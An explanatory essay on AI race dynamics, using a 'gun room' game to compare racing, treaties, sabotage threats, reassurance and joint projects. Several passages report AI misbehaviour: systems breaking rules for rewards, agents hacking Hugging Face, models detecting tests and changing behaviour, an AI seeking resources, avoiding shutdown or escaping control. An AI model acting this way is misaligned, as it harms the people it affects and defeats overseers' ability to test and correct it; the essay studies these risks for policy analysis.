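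Income matters even if two countries want only to slow down. In one example from the RAND model, winning was worth 10 and the extra danger from racing counted as a loss of 1. Cooperation was stable if AGI had a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but this assumed that racing and slowing down were equally profitable until AGI arrived. If racing earns a country just 0.15 more per round, cooperation fails. If the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 10 per cent, an extra 0.09 is enough, because the countries expect to give up the income for longer.

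The cost of restraint depends on what the rivals agree to leave alone. Under an agreement not to build superintelligence, companies could keep selling their existing models and would lose only what the next ones might have earned.

### Nobody knows where the danger starts

The people in the gun room know that the gun is loaded, but AI specialists disagree about whether and when AI will become dangerous. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was an even chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that forty per cent thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, and adds that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

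The unilateralist's curse applies to this disagreement too. If each developer stops just below the level at which it thinks AI becomes uncontrollable, the one with the highest estimate decides how far AI goes. If errors in the estimates are independent and average zero, the highest of four will typically be about one standard deviation too high, and the highest of twenty about 1.9. One of the twenty developers would therefore probably go too far, even if all of them acted in good faith.

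Uncertainty about AI can help restraint in some ways. Restraint can unravel when everyone knows when it will end, and nobody knows exactly when AI will become decisive. Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are also unlikely to start a preventive war over it. But they may not worry about losing control of it either, and in the gun room the fear of an accident is what makes waiting attractive. If the true risk is 10 per cent and Rose believes it is 5, she will reach for the gun even if she is certain that Colin won't. On balance, disagreement about the danger probably makes restraint harder.

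### The gun may not need a hand

A gun does nothing until somebody picks it up, but an AI system may act against its owner's wishes. *Triple Risk* says AI systems already knowingly break rules to get rewards, and cites the investigations into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

An AI that its owner can't control gives the owner no advantage over anyone. This ought to make restraint easier, because a state gains less by building it first. But like any shared danger, it deters a state only if that state thinks its rival might wait too.

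The danger also lasts longer than it does with the gun, which is most likely to explode when somebody lifts it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that developers might prevent misalignment or misuse for some time but suffer a catastrophe later, when the systems or the people using them have changed. The winner of the race therefore faces a hazard rate too. If a superintelligence under human control had a 2 per cent chance of escaping that control each year, the chance that it was still under control would fall to about half after 34 years.

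An AI that can act for itself also becomes a party to the rivalry. People may fear that it will gain an advantage over them, and it may expect them to shut it down, so each could have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Simpler systems could start a fight without that reasoning. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to one another so fast that they do serious harm before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of 2010. Restraint among political leaders wouldn't prevent that, because none of them would have decided to attack.

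### There can be many guns

Whoever holds the only gun in the room can keep the others away from it, but a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. On a five-level security scale cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, only the highest level protects a model against the best-resourced states, and most people who study the question put AI companies at level 2 or 3. Rivals can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. A company may also publish its weights for anyone to download, which has no close parallel in the nuclear world.

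Copying reduces the loss from coming second, so states have less reason to hurry. In Tan's example, deployment costs 1 and is 90 per cent safe. If the loser gets nothing, a state deploys once AGI is worth 1.1. If the loser gets a quarter of the value, the state waits until AGI is worth 2.2, and if the loser gets two fifths, it waits until AGI is worth 5.6.

Copying makes restraint easier between two governments that fear each other, but harder when the danger comes from small groups. It puts the technology within reach of more people, and each of them adds to the chance that restraint breaks. Brundage thinks that a model merely good enough to design a new pathogen will probably spread faster than effective safeguards. He expects a period in which only the most capable models help attackers much, when a great deal will depend on which models companies publish.

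Copying protects the laggard less when progress is faster. *Triple Risk* quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, someone six months behind would be missing about five years of progress at the ordinary rate. A freely available model a few months behind the best private one could therefore be a good substitute while progress is slow, but a poor one if progress speeds up sharply.

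### Could the winner dominate everyone?

The speed of progress is also central to the dispute over decisive strategic advantage. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* also requires such an advantage to last indefinitely, so a lead that rivals can copy within a year doesn't qualify.

#### The case that a lead could be decisive

People who expect a decisive advantage usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In Delaney's account, a small lead could then grow, because the first group to automate its research would improve faster than its rivals, interfere with their work, and turn its lead into economic, industrial and finally military superiority. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of this view, including Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI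 far above it, and that the resulting military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a more concrete way AI could weaken deterrence, without a wonder weapon. A nuclear power can survive a first strike today because finding and destroying all its submarines, mobile launchers and silos at once would cost too much. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. Satellites could then find submarines, underwater drones could follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop any missiles that survived. The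 side without such AI would still pay today's prices for every new silo or submarine.

However, his figures suggest that the tenfold saving would be difficult. At two American launch companies, research and administration account for roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale replies in part that engineering and testing make up most of the price of many components.

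Even a tenfold saving may be too small. In his illustration, the cost of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold saving, while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. A tenfold saving would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

#### The case that it would not be

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a state using AI to dominate its rivals. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, say that AI could give a state unrivalled power to coerce others if it undermined nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of a country's 500 warheads, 25 would remain, and a missile shield that stopped four out of five would still let five through. AI might also help the defender more than the attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications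 of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than detection.

Armed forces may also be slow to turn better AI into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could limit how fast factories make them. Pimpale's forecast doesn't depend on robots, because he thinks most of the cost of aerospace manufacturing is desk work. But someone would still have to build and launch the satellites before the rival realized their purpose.

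Imitation might be fast enough to close the gap. Each increase in data and computing power has tended to bring a smaller improvement, so catching up is easier than moving ahead. AI that discovers much better algorithms could break this pattern. Delaney adds that a thief needs enough computers to use what it steals, and that China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the United States.

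He also separates being able to win from being able to win without heavy losses. A country with a decisive advantage could defeat any opponent but might lose a few cities in the process, so it might decide that conquest wasn't worth it. The United States may have reasoned this way between 1945 and 1949.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI uses the dispute to argue against the idea that the winner of the race will rule the world. The winner won't rule if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve it, which endangers everyone, whoever wins. The first point is convincing if ruling the world means military domination. The second shows that the race is dangerous, but a government could accept that and still prefer to be the one that breaks deterrence.

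States will act on their beliefs before anyone settles the argument. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. According to Pimpale, states that merely feared for their deterrent would have reason to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching before an attack lands.

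### The triple risk of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026 by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, argues that the United States would run three risks by racing to superintelligence: it could lose the race, it could start a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI.

Of these, the risk of losing is the weakest argument against racing, because a country that stays out can lose too. It matters mainly to people who assume that America would win. It also supports the paper's warning against provoking China, since nobody can lose if no race starts. Rendall and his colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They note that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

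War could start in several ways. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Countries can't count AI systems the way they count missiles, and tests of AI's abilities are imprecise, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. A country that saw a rival's AI improving explosively might attack to stop it.

The paper gives reasons to doubt this last possibility, too. Bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over apparently harmless research is hard to imagine, and cyberattacks might not work. But the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

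The paper describes loss of control as the new risk, and possibly the worst. Developers train AI by rewarding what it does, and largely don't know why it does it. Many goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Whatever its goal, an AI would usually be more likely to achieve it if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, so it could harm people without hating them. A race would leave less time for safety research, draw people away from it, and encourage secrecy.

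Rendall and his colleagues also address Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. They reply that his plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also requires a government that wants to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of one in Washington.

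The paper is less convincing when it warns against complacency by saying that nuclear deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run. That isn't true if the yearly risk of failure falls fast enough, though the main argument doesn't depend on it.

### What if the gun is not loaded?

Some critics think superintelligence is not the kind of danger these arguments assume. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion replies to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty to ban superintelligence. The essay rejects the claims that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, that machines could improve themselves without limit, and that they would develop goals of their own.

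It compares intelligence to beauty, which is a matter of judgement. People have many different abilities, and a machine that passes the bar exam isn't necessarily a competent lawyer. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on test scores. But a machine that was far better only at cyberattacks or weapons design might be enough for a country to threaten its rivals.

On self-improvement, the essay says that programs have been writing other programs for decades, that telling a chatbot in English what to do is the logical end of that development, and that almost every real process levels off. The last point is a strong objection to unlimited improvement, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Delaney reports the view that chip production and algorithms still have many orders of magnitude left to grow. AI that levelled off well above human ability could still be decisive.

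The essay calls it preposterous that machines would decide to exterminate humanity as a nuisance. *Triple Risk* is concerned instead with harm that machines do in pursuit of other goals. The essay also says that computers are easier to understand than before because users can now read a chatbot's reasoning. This is less reassuring if, as *Triple Risk* reports, leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

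James Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and his colleagues answer that something hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine, isn't necessarily unlikely.

The best argument in the *Persuasion* essay is that stopping AI could mean losing its benefits. The same AI that could design a deadly virus could help develop a vaccine, and AI might also help against asteroids, climate change or famine. The essay accepts that AI can be dangerous and calls for independent experts to test and approve at least the more powerful systems, but it opposes a ban.

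These arguments may justify a lower estimate of the risk, but a sceptic can't defend racing just by showing that catastrophe is unlikely, because with the payoffs in the gun table, reaching for the gun while Colin waits is a mistake at any risk above 7.3 per cent.

### What each view implies for racing

People who argue about whether to race often disagree about how much the winner gains and, separately, how likely a catastrophe is. The gun table shows what happens when each answer changes. If AI is decisive, coming first is worth 1 and coming second −1. If it isn't, suppose coming first is worth 0.3 and coming second 0.1. Leaving AI alone is still worth 0.2 and a catastrophe −10, and the risk is the same whether one side races or both do.

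| View of AI | Risk of catastrophe | What a state should do |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive and fairly safe | 5% | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Decisive and dangerous | 10% | Hold back if at least 75% sure that the rival will |
| Dangerous but not decisive | 10% | Hold back if at least 9% sure that the rival will |
| Neither decisive nor dangerous | close to 0 | Compete as in any other industry |

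The third row shows that the trust a state needs to hold back depends heavily on whether AI gives a decisive advantage, which is disputed. If coming second is tolerable, a state needs very little trust. Even if its rival is certain to race, it should hold back if joining in would raise the risk from 10 to 11 per cent. If AI is decisive, joining in would have to raise the risk to 19 per cent before the state should hold back against the same rival.

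A sceptic, in the last row, sees no catastrophe to avoid and so thinks restraint only gives up useful technology. But rivals may disagree about the danger. If Rose picks up the gun because she thinks it is empty, and Colin thinks it is loaded and decisive, his best reply when the risks are equal is still to reach for it too.

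## Ways to keep rivals from seizing: inspection, threats, reassurance and shared control

If Rose expects Colin to reach for the gun, her best reply is usually to reach too, and he reasons the same way about her. Four arrangements could change this. Inspectors can show each of them what the other is doing. Either can threaten to wreck the other's attempt. Whoever is ahead can try to prove that the loser will be safe, or the two can take charge of the gun together. (Tan's proposals to share the prize and to make the winner put up a deposit change the payoffs directly.)

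### Inspection

When the risk of an explosion is 10 per cent, Rose waits only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that Colin will. Inspection can give her that confidence without changing what either of them wants. When the risk is 5 per cent, she would reach for the gun even if she were certain that he would wait, because reaching alone is worth 0.45 to her and leaving the gun alone is worth 0.2. Inspection then also has to make cheating worse than waiting. Suppose inspectors who catch a cheat in time can take the gun away and impose a penalty that leaves the cheat with −0.3. Cheating becomes worse than waiting once the chance of being caught in time is more than one in three, so inspection can miss many cheats and still work if those it catches are punished.

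One of the most detailed plans of this kind for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran it.

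The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

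The upper limit on training computation is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the computation limit low because nobody knows how much is dangerous.

To enforce these limits, inspectors would monitor AI chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would allow a finished model to run but make training a new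 one impractical with 2025 methods. Monitors would track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single firm, ASML, supplies a machine that TSMC needs to make them.

Counting chips is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. The draft uses an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower limit could produce a model as good as one that now requires a run at the upper limit. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or reduces the computation needed to train it. Governments would check for banned research through interviews, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues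 think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The research ban is the weakest part of the plan. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, examines such bans in a 2026 essay on slowing AI development. He thinks one government could be fairly confident that another wasn't building new data centres. It would be much harder to rule out a secret team of researchers with some chips the inspectors had missed. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed how hard it is to rule out secret research. Surveillance thorough enough to do so would be frightening in itself. He expects controls on chips to hold for at least a few years, but doubts they could hold for decades.

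Under the MIRI draft treaty, a country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, other members could disrupt its project by stronger means. Countries outside the treaty couldn't buy AI chips, which gives them a reason to join. The draft gives both leading powers a veto, whereas under the Baruch Plan no veto could have protected a violator. The veto makes it easier for the two powers to sign, but it leaves no higher body to enforce the treaty against them, so if one cheats, the other has to respond on its own authority.

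#### Is breakout too quick to stop?

Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty was that a country could break out of it before anyone reacted. The MIRI draft seems especially open to this objection because it leaves the chips working. The speed of a breakout depends on how much computation superintelligence requires, which nobody knows. The figures in the table use an assumed requirement of 1,000 times the treaty's upper limit, and are scaled up from the draft's estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit.

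| Chips available | Time to reach the treaty's limit | Time to reach superintelligence | The same, after four years of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 2,000 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years | 5 months |
| 100,000 H100s | under 3 hours | 4 months | a day and a half |

A large data centre could break the treaty's limit in an afternoon, and inspectors on the site would notice at once. On these assumptions, the rest of the world would then have four months to stop it. A hidden centre with 1,000 chips, roughly the size at which Scher and colleagues become unsure that intelligence services could find it, would take a generation. The last column assumes that secret research continues at the old pace for four years. In that case, the large centre needs less than two days and the hidden one needs months. So whether inspectors can stop a breakout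 depends mostly on the research ban, the part of the treaty they are least able to check.

Scher and colleagues consider a stricter version in which countries dismantle their chips and chip factories, so that a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They prefer to keep the chips because people benefit from running existing models. To slow a breakout, they would gather the chips in a few known places, where other countries could disable them, and allow a cap on yearly chip production. They say they are optimistic that this would be enough, though this is a judgement rather than an estimate. They also warn that delay makes the problem worse, because once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, inspectors have to police every use of it as well.

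### Threats

The MIRI treaty relies on force only as a last resort, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the threat of force the main safeguard. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

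Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have a strong reason to intervene when a state rushes to develop AI. The state may lose control of its AI, which would endanger everybody, or keep control and be able to threaten its rivals' survival. Rivals could respond with anything from covert interference with a training run to a physical attack on a data centre. A state that foresees this has nothing to gain by rushing. They claim that the major AI powers are already in this position, whether or not they have noticed.

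Ordinary punishment is useless against a rival who already has a decisive strategic advantage. MAIM avoids this problem by relying on sabotage while the rival is still vulnerable. In the gun room, this means striking Colin's hand as he reaches. If the gun carries a 5 per cent risk, Rose's expected payoff from letting him take it is −1.45. Suppose that striking his hand always stops him and leaves the gun on the table, unless it starts a fight as bad as the explosion. She should strike as long as the chance of such a fight is below about 16 per cent, so her threat is believable even if she hates violence.

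Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, works only if a state can see its rival pulling ahead, and the decisive advance may be an algorithm that leaves no trace outside the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent, which brings back much of the inspection that the threat was supposed to replace. The state must also still be able to damage the project once it detects the advance. Carlsmith thinks the arrangement looks dangerously unstable because it would fail if a country learned to defend its projects against sabotage. A rival who saw those defences going up would have to strike before they were finished. But he sees a serious advantage in MAIM, because it could grow out of existing rivalries without anyone negotiating a treaty.

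#### Where is the red line?

Whoever makes a threat also has to tell the other side what will trigger it. Companies improve their AI every month, and, as Delaney noted, no single step has to look like a bid for dominance.

Suppose Rose isn't sure whether Colin is reaching for the gun or for his glass. If striking his hand carries a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous fight, she should strike once she is 31 per cent sure that he wants the gun, which means she will often strike when he only wanted his glass. If the chance of a fight is 1 per cent, the threshold falls to 6 per cent. Similarly, a threat of quiet, low-risk sabotage is easier to believe, but a frightened state also needs less evidence before carrying it out. If the target was doing nothing it thought forbidden, it may treat the sabotage as an unprovoked attack and respond in kind.

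Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this. They say keeping MAIM stable could require care, and propose that states tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions. They also want data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. But they list defining these thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, by which they mean ones that keep changing and have no purely technical solution. That description is fair, and it does not answer the critics' main point. Delaney's point that vagueness can make a government more careful is a partial defence, but a government that believes it is about to lose everything may read the same vagueness as permission to strike first.

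Hendrycks also defends MAIM by rejecting the gentler alternative, reassurance. In a 2025 article that *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes, he and Adam Khoja claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [superintelligence] against them", which, if true, would make reassurance hopeless.

### Reassurance

At a 10 per cent risk, Rose needs to be 75 per cent sure that Colin will leave the gun alone, because losing it to him is worth −1 to her. If he could convince her that losing it would be worth 0, she would need to be only 60 per cent sure. She would also have less reason to attack him while he was still unarmed.

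*Demonstrating Restraint* works out how the United States might offer this kind of assurance. The paper uses "restraint" to mean showing beforehand that America wouldn't "trample" other countries, its term for using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. This differs from leaving the technology alone, because America might still build AI that gave it such an advantage.

Its appendix uses a small model to explain the difficulty. America is either a restrained state, which gains nothing by trampling its rival, or an aggressive one, which gains V. The rival can't tell which. It can start a preventive war in which both sides lose c, or it can let America go ahead and risk losing more than c. America promises not to trample the rival and will suffer a penalty m if it breaks the promise.

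An aggressive America keeps its promise only if m, the penalty for breaking it, is at least as large as V. Suppose V is 8 and m is 5. The aggressive state makes the promise, breaks it once it has the advantage, and comes out 3 ahead. A restrained state would make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it. If m is 8 or more, both kinds of state keep the promise and the rival is safe, although it still doesn't know which kind it faces. The promise itself would expose an aggressor only if m exceeded V plus c and the aggressor preferred war now to leaving its advantage unused.

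America might instead try to prove its good faith by spending a great deal of money or giving something up in advance. In this model, the rival would learn nothing from this. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a war, so it would make the same sacrifice just as willingly.

To deter a state from breaking a promise not to seize the technology, the penalty has to be bigger than the value of dominating the world. The usual penalty is a bad reputation, which a state can tolerate if it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Even a president who makes the promise sincerely may lose an election or change their mind once the power is real.

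#### Promises that are harder to break

One way to create a larger penalty is to put something valuable in another country's hands. America could house many of its AI chips in a place it didn't control and use them over a network. If it attacked anyone, the hosts could seize or destroy the chips. Losing the chips may matter little to a country that has just become immensely rich, and a country strong enough to overpower its rivals might take them back. But it would then have to strike two targets at once, which is harder than striking one.

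A more ambitious approach would make trampling impossible. Developers might train AI systems to refuse to help with it, or engineers might design weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked. But nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably. A rival would also have to confirm that no secret system lacked the safeguard, and that today's system wouldn't help build a successor without it. Even an AI that refused all military work might make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons.

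Some measures are possible now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes each measure as weak, with the hope that several together would be stronger. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for secret weapons designed by AI might alert rivals that such weapons were on the way.

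Hendrycks and Khoja are right that none of this would satisfy a rival who was sure that America was about to gain total dominance and wanted to use it. Most governments are less certain than that. Suppose a rival rates the harm from America gaining and abusing such an advantage at 10, and the harm from a preventive war at 2, so that it attacks if it thinks the chance of that abuse is above 20 per cent. If it is certain that America will gain the advantage, it stays peaceful only if it thinks America is less than 20 per cent likely to abuse it. But if it sees only a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that America would then get it, it stays peaceful even if it thinks America would be 66 per cent likely to abuse it. Under that much uncertainty, a little reassurance can do a lot to prevent an attack. But the uncertainty disappears as the technology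 gets closer, so these signals become less effective when rivals are most afraid.

### A shared project

If Rose and Colin hold the gun together, neither has to fear that the other will get it first. For AI, this would mean one international project in place of several national ones. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, so the project would need the same inspection as a moratorium.

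A joint project ends the race, but an accident is still possible because somebody still picks up the gun. Suppose a jointly held gun is worth 0.5 to each rival, compared with 0.2 for leaving it on the table and −10 for an explosion. Picking it up together is worthwhile only if the risk of an explosion is below about 2.9 per cent. A joint project could bring the risk closer to that figure than a race would, since nobody would have to skip tests to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one of the conditions that might eventually justify lifting their moratorium, so they see it as coming after a long pause.

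The harder problem with shared control is deciding who gives the orders. If Rose and Colin can each use the AI alone, either can use it against the other. If both have to agree, they are safe from each other, but a quarrel can stop them from acting in an emergency. They could require both to agree before using the AI and let either one switch it off. That is probably the best rule for two partners, but it works only if people obey it. The machines have to be on somebody's territory, and the host's soldiers can reach them first. A scientist could also copy the model's weights and give one partner an AI that it controls alone.

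Countries might try to avoid these problems by keeping separate projects and letting a neutral body approve each step. Carlsmith points out that governments already do this at home, where the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any and manufacturers still compete. He sees no equivalent between hostile states. To judge whether a new American AI model was safe, an international body would need to see how it worked, and Washington would assume that anything inspectors saw would reach Beijing. The leading country would lose its lead if it agreed to this, and the body couldn't judge the model if it refused. If countries did share everything, their separate projects would start to merge into one.

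Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is this pull towards a single centre of power, especially if one country or alliance uses military supremacy to enforce the rules. A joint project with several governments on its board would at least have some internal opposition. Scher and colleagues reply to similar worries about their own treaty that, if companies continue as they are, between one and ten people could control the first superintelligence.

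### Rewards and penalties

An early model suggests that it matters how a group punishes carelessness. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos, 2020) models developers racing towards a powerful AI. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that seem to work for others. Developers who skip precautions move faster but risk disaster. A careful developer can give up some of its own speed to slow down a reckless one or speed up another careful one.

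Penalties reduced reckless behaviour when the danger was high, but held back useful work when the danger was low enough for society to benefit from speed. Rewards for careful developers didn't have this drawback, and in several cases produced safe development at a higher speed. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), a later study by the same researchers, let developers choose whether to promise to be safe and punished only those who broke the promise. This gave good results in all the short races examined.

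These findings apply better to companies under a common regulator than to rivals with a loaded gun on the table between them. Evolutionary models assume many races, in which players see what works and copy it, but nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone. People may also respond less to danger than the models assume, as the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment did.

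### What restraint costs

Carlsmith supports serious efforts to slow AI when safety requires it, but he objects to advocates who treat delay as harmless. Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and protect civilisation from other disasters, so postponing it could mean more deaths. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance that something other than AI ruins humanity's future at roughly 0.1 per cent. If superintelligence would end both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of losing control by at least 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares about the survival of civilisation, or nearly 1 point for someone who cares only about people alive today.

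He thinks that the first few years of delay would easily pass this test. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year of delay cuts the risk by 2 points. By the eleventh year the cut is below 0.75 points, so people who count only present lives should want to go ahead, while those who count the survival of civilisation should wait 29 years.

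If nobody does safety research, the risk stays at 20 per cent and every year of waiting is a loss. A badly designed moratorium could cause this by stopping safety research along with everything else. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the research, because human specialists are few and slow. That requires capable models and many chips, which a moratorium tries to limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that the plan is safe, since an AI clever enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use the time to increase human intelligence first, but Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, which is too long for a pause of only a few years.

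He would therefore replace the single long pause with a series of checks. Developers would have to show that each new stage was safe before starting it, and officials would weigh the danger of continuing against the danger of waiting. They might have to relax the standard if an illegal project was catching up.

Restraint can also help an authoritarian rival, because a democracy that regulates its own companies or gives inspectors its secrets may lose its lead. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up America's lead. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too unwilling to discuss this problem, and he doesn't accept that the danger of extinction makes the danger of permanent dictatorship negligible. His worries about power also apply to racing, since a country that wins outright may face no check on its power.

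### Two leaders and a third close behind

A third person, Mara, now joins the table. Rose and Colin are tied for the lead in AI, and each has ten times Mara's computing power. The arrangements differ in whose consent Rose needs before she can start, and in what is likely to go wrong first.

| Arrangement | Does Rose need Colin's consent? | Does she need Mara's? | What is likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|---|
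| Inspection | Yes | Not if Mara has to buy her chips from the leaders | Secret research |
| Threats | No | No | An attack made by mistake or blamed on the wrong state |
| Reassurance | No | No | Belief in Rose's promises, as her power grows |
| Shared project | Yes | Yes, unless the leaders force her to stop | Agreement about who is in command |

If Rose and Colin stop and Mara doesn't, their agreement won't last long. Carlsmith estimates that, at the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a country with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could reach the level where they stopped in a little over two years, and a country with a hundredth could do it in about four and a half. Scher and colleagues expect somebody else to catch up in a couple of years if only America and China pause, and in about six months if America pauses alone. If Mara depends on chips that the leaders control, they can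 offer her a supply in return for letting inspectors in. If she can make her own, they have to persuade or threaten her.

Threats get more dangerous with a third state. Adding one raises the number of ways for one state to attack another by mistake from two to six. If each has a 2 per cent chance of happening in a year, the time until there is an even chance of a mistaken attack falls from 17 years to less than six. Blame is also harder to assign. If Colin is Rose's only rival, she knows he is responsible when someone secretly damages her project. Once Mara is also a rival, Rose may retaliate against the wrong person, and Mara may see an advantage in letting the leaders wreck each other's work.

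Rose's promises don't bind Colin, so Mara has to trust them both. If she sees a 15 per cent chance of being trampled by each, independently, her total risk is about 28 per cent. The country in the earlier example would tolerate a 15 per cent risk but go to war over anything above 20. A joint project between the two leaders would frighten her more, because she would face a single opponent with both leaders' chips. If they let her join, they have to choose between majority voting, which lets any two members outvote the third, and a veto for every member, which lets the weakest block the other two.

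Inspection looks like the best foundation, because it is the only one of the four that can slow all three states without requiring them to trust or obey one another. It would still need a threat behind it, preferably a limited one that all three states had agreed to in advance, so that a response to cheating didn't look like the start of a war. Rose can begin reassurance today without anyone's permission. A joint project requires the most trust, so it makes more sense after years of successful inspection than in place of them. If Rose and Colin hold back while Mara stays out, she will take the lead in about two years.

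## How long AI developers' own restraint has lasted

No treaty, inspectorate or joint project yet limits how fast companies develop the most advanced AI, so most restraint has come from the companies themselves. They have made pledges about what they would do in certain circumstances, but these lasted for years without leading to any publicly known pause. Two companies have paused some of their work, but only in 2026 and only for days or weeks at a time.

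### Promises to stop

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the most unusual promise. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and start helping it. The charter's example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI itself decides whether a rival has met this condition, and it has never announced that one has. A company that believes it is the safest developer can race indefinitely without breaking such a promise. Tan's "saviour premium" describes the same belief.

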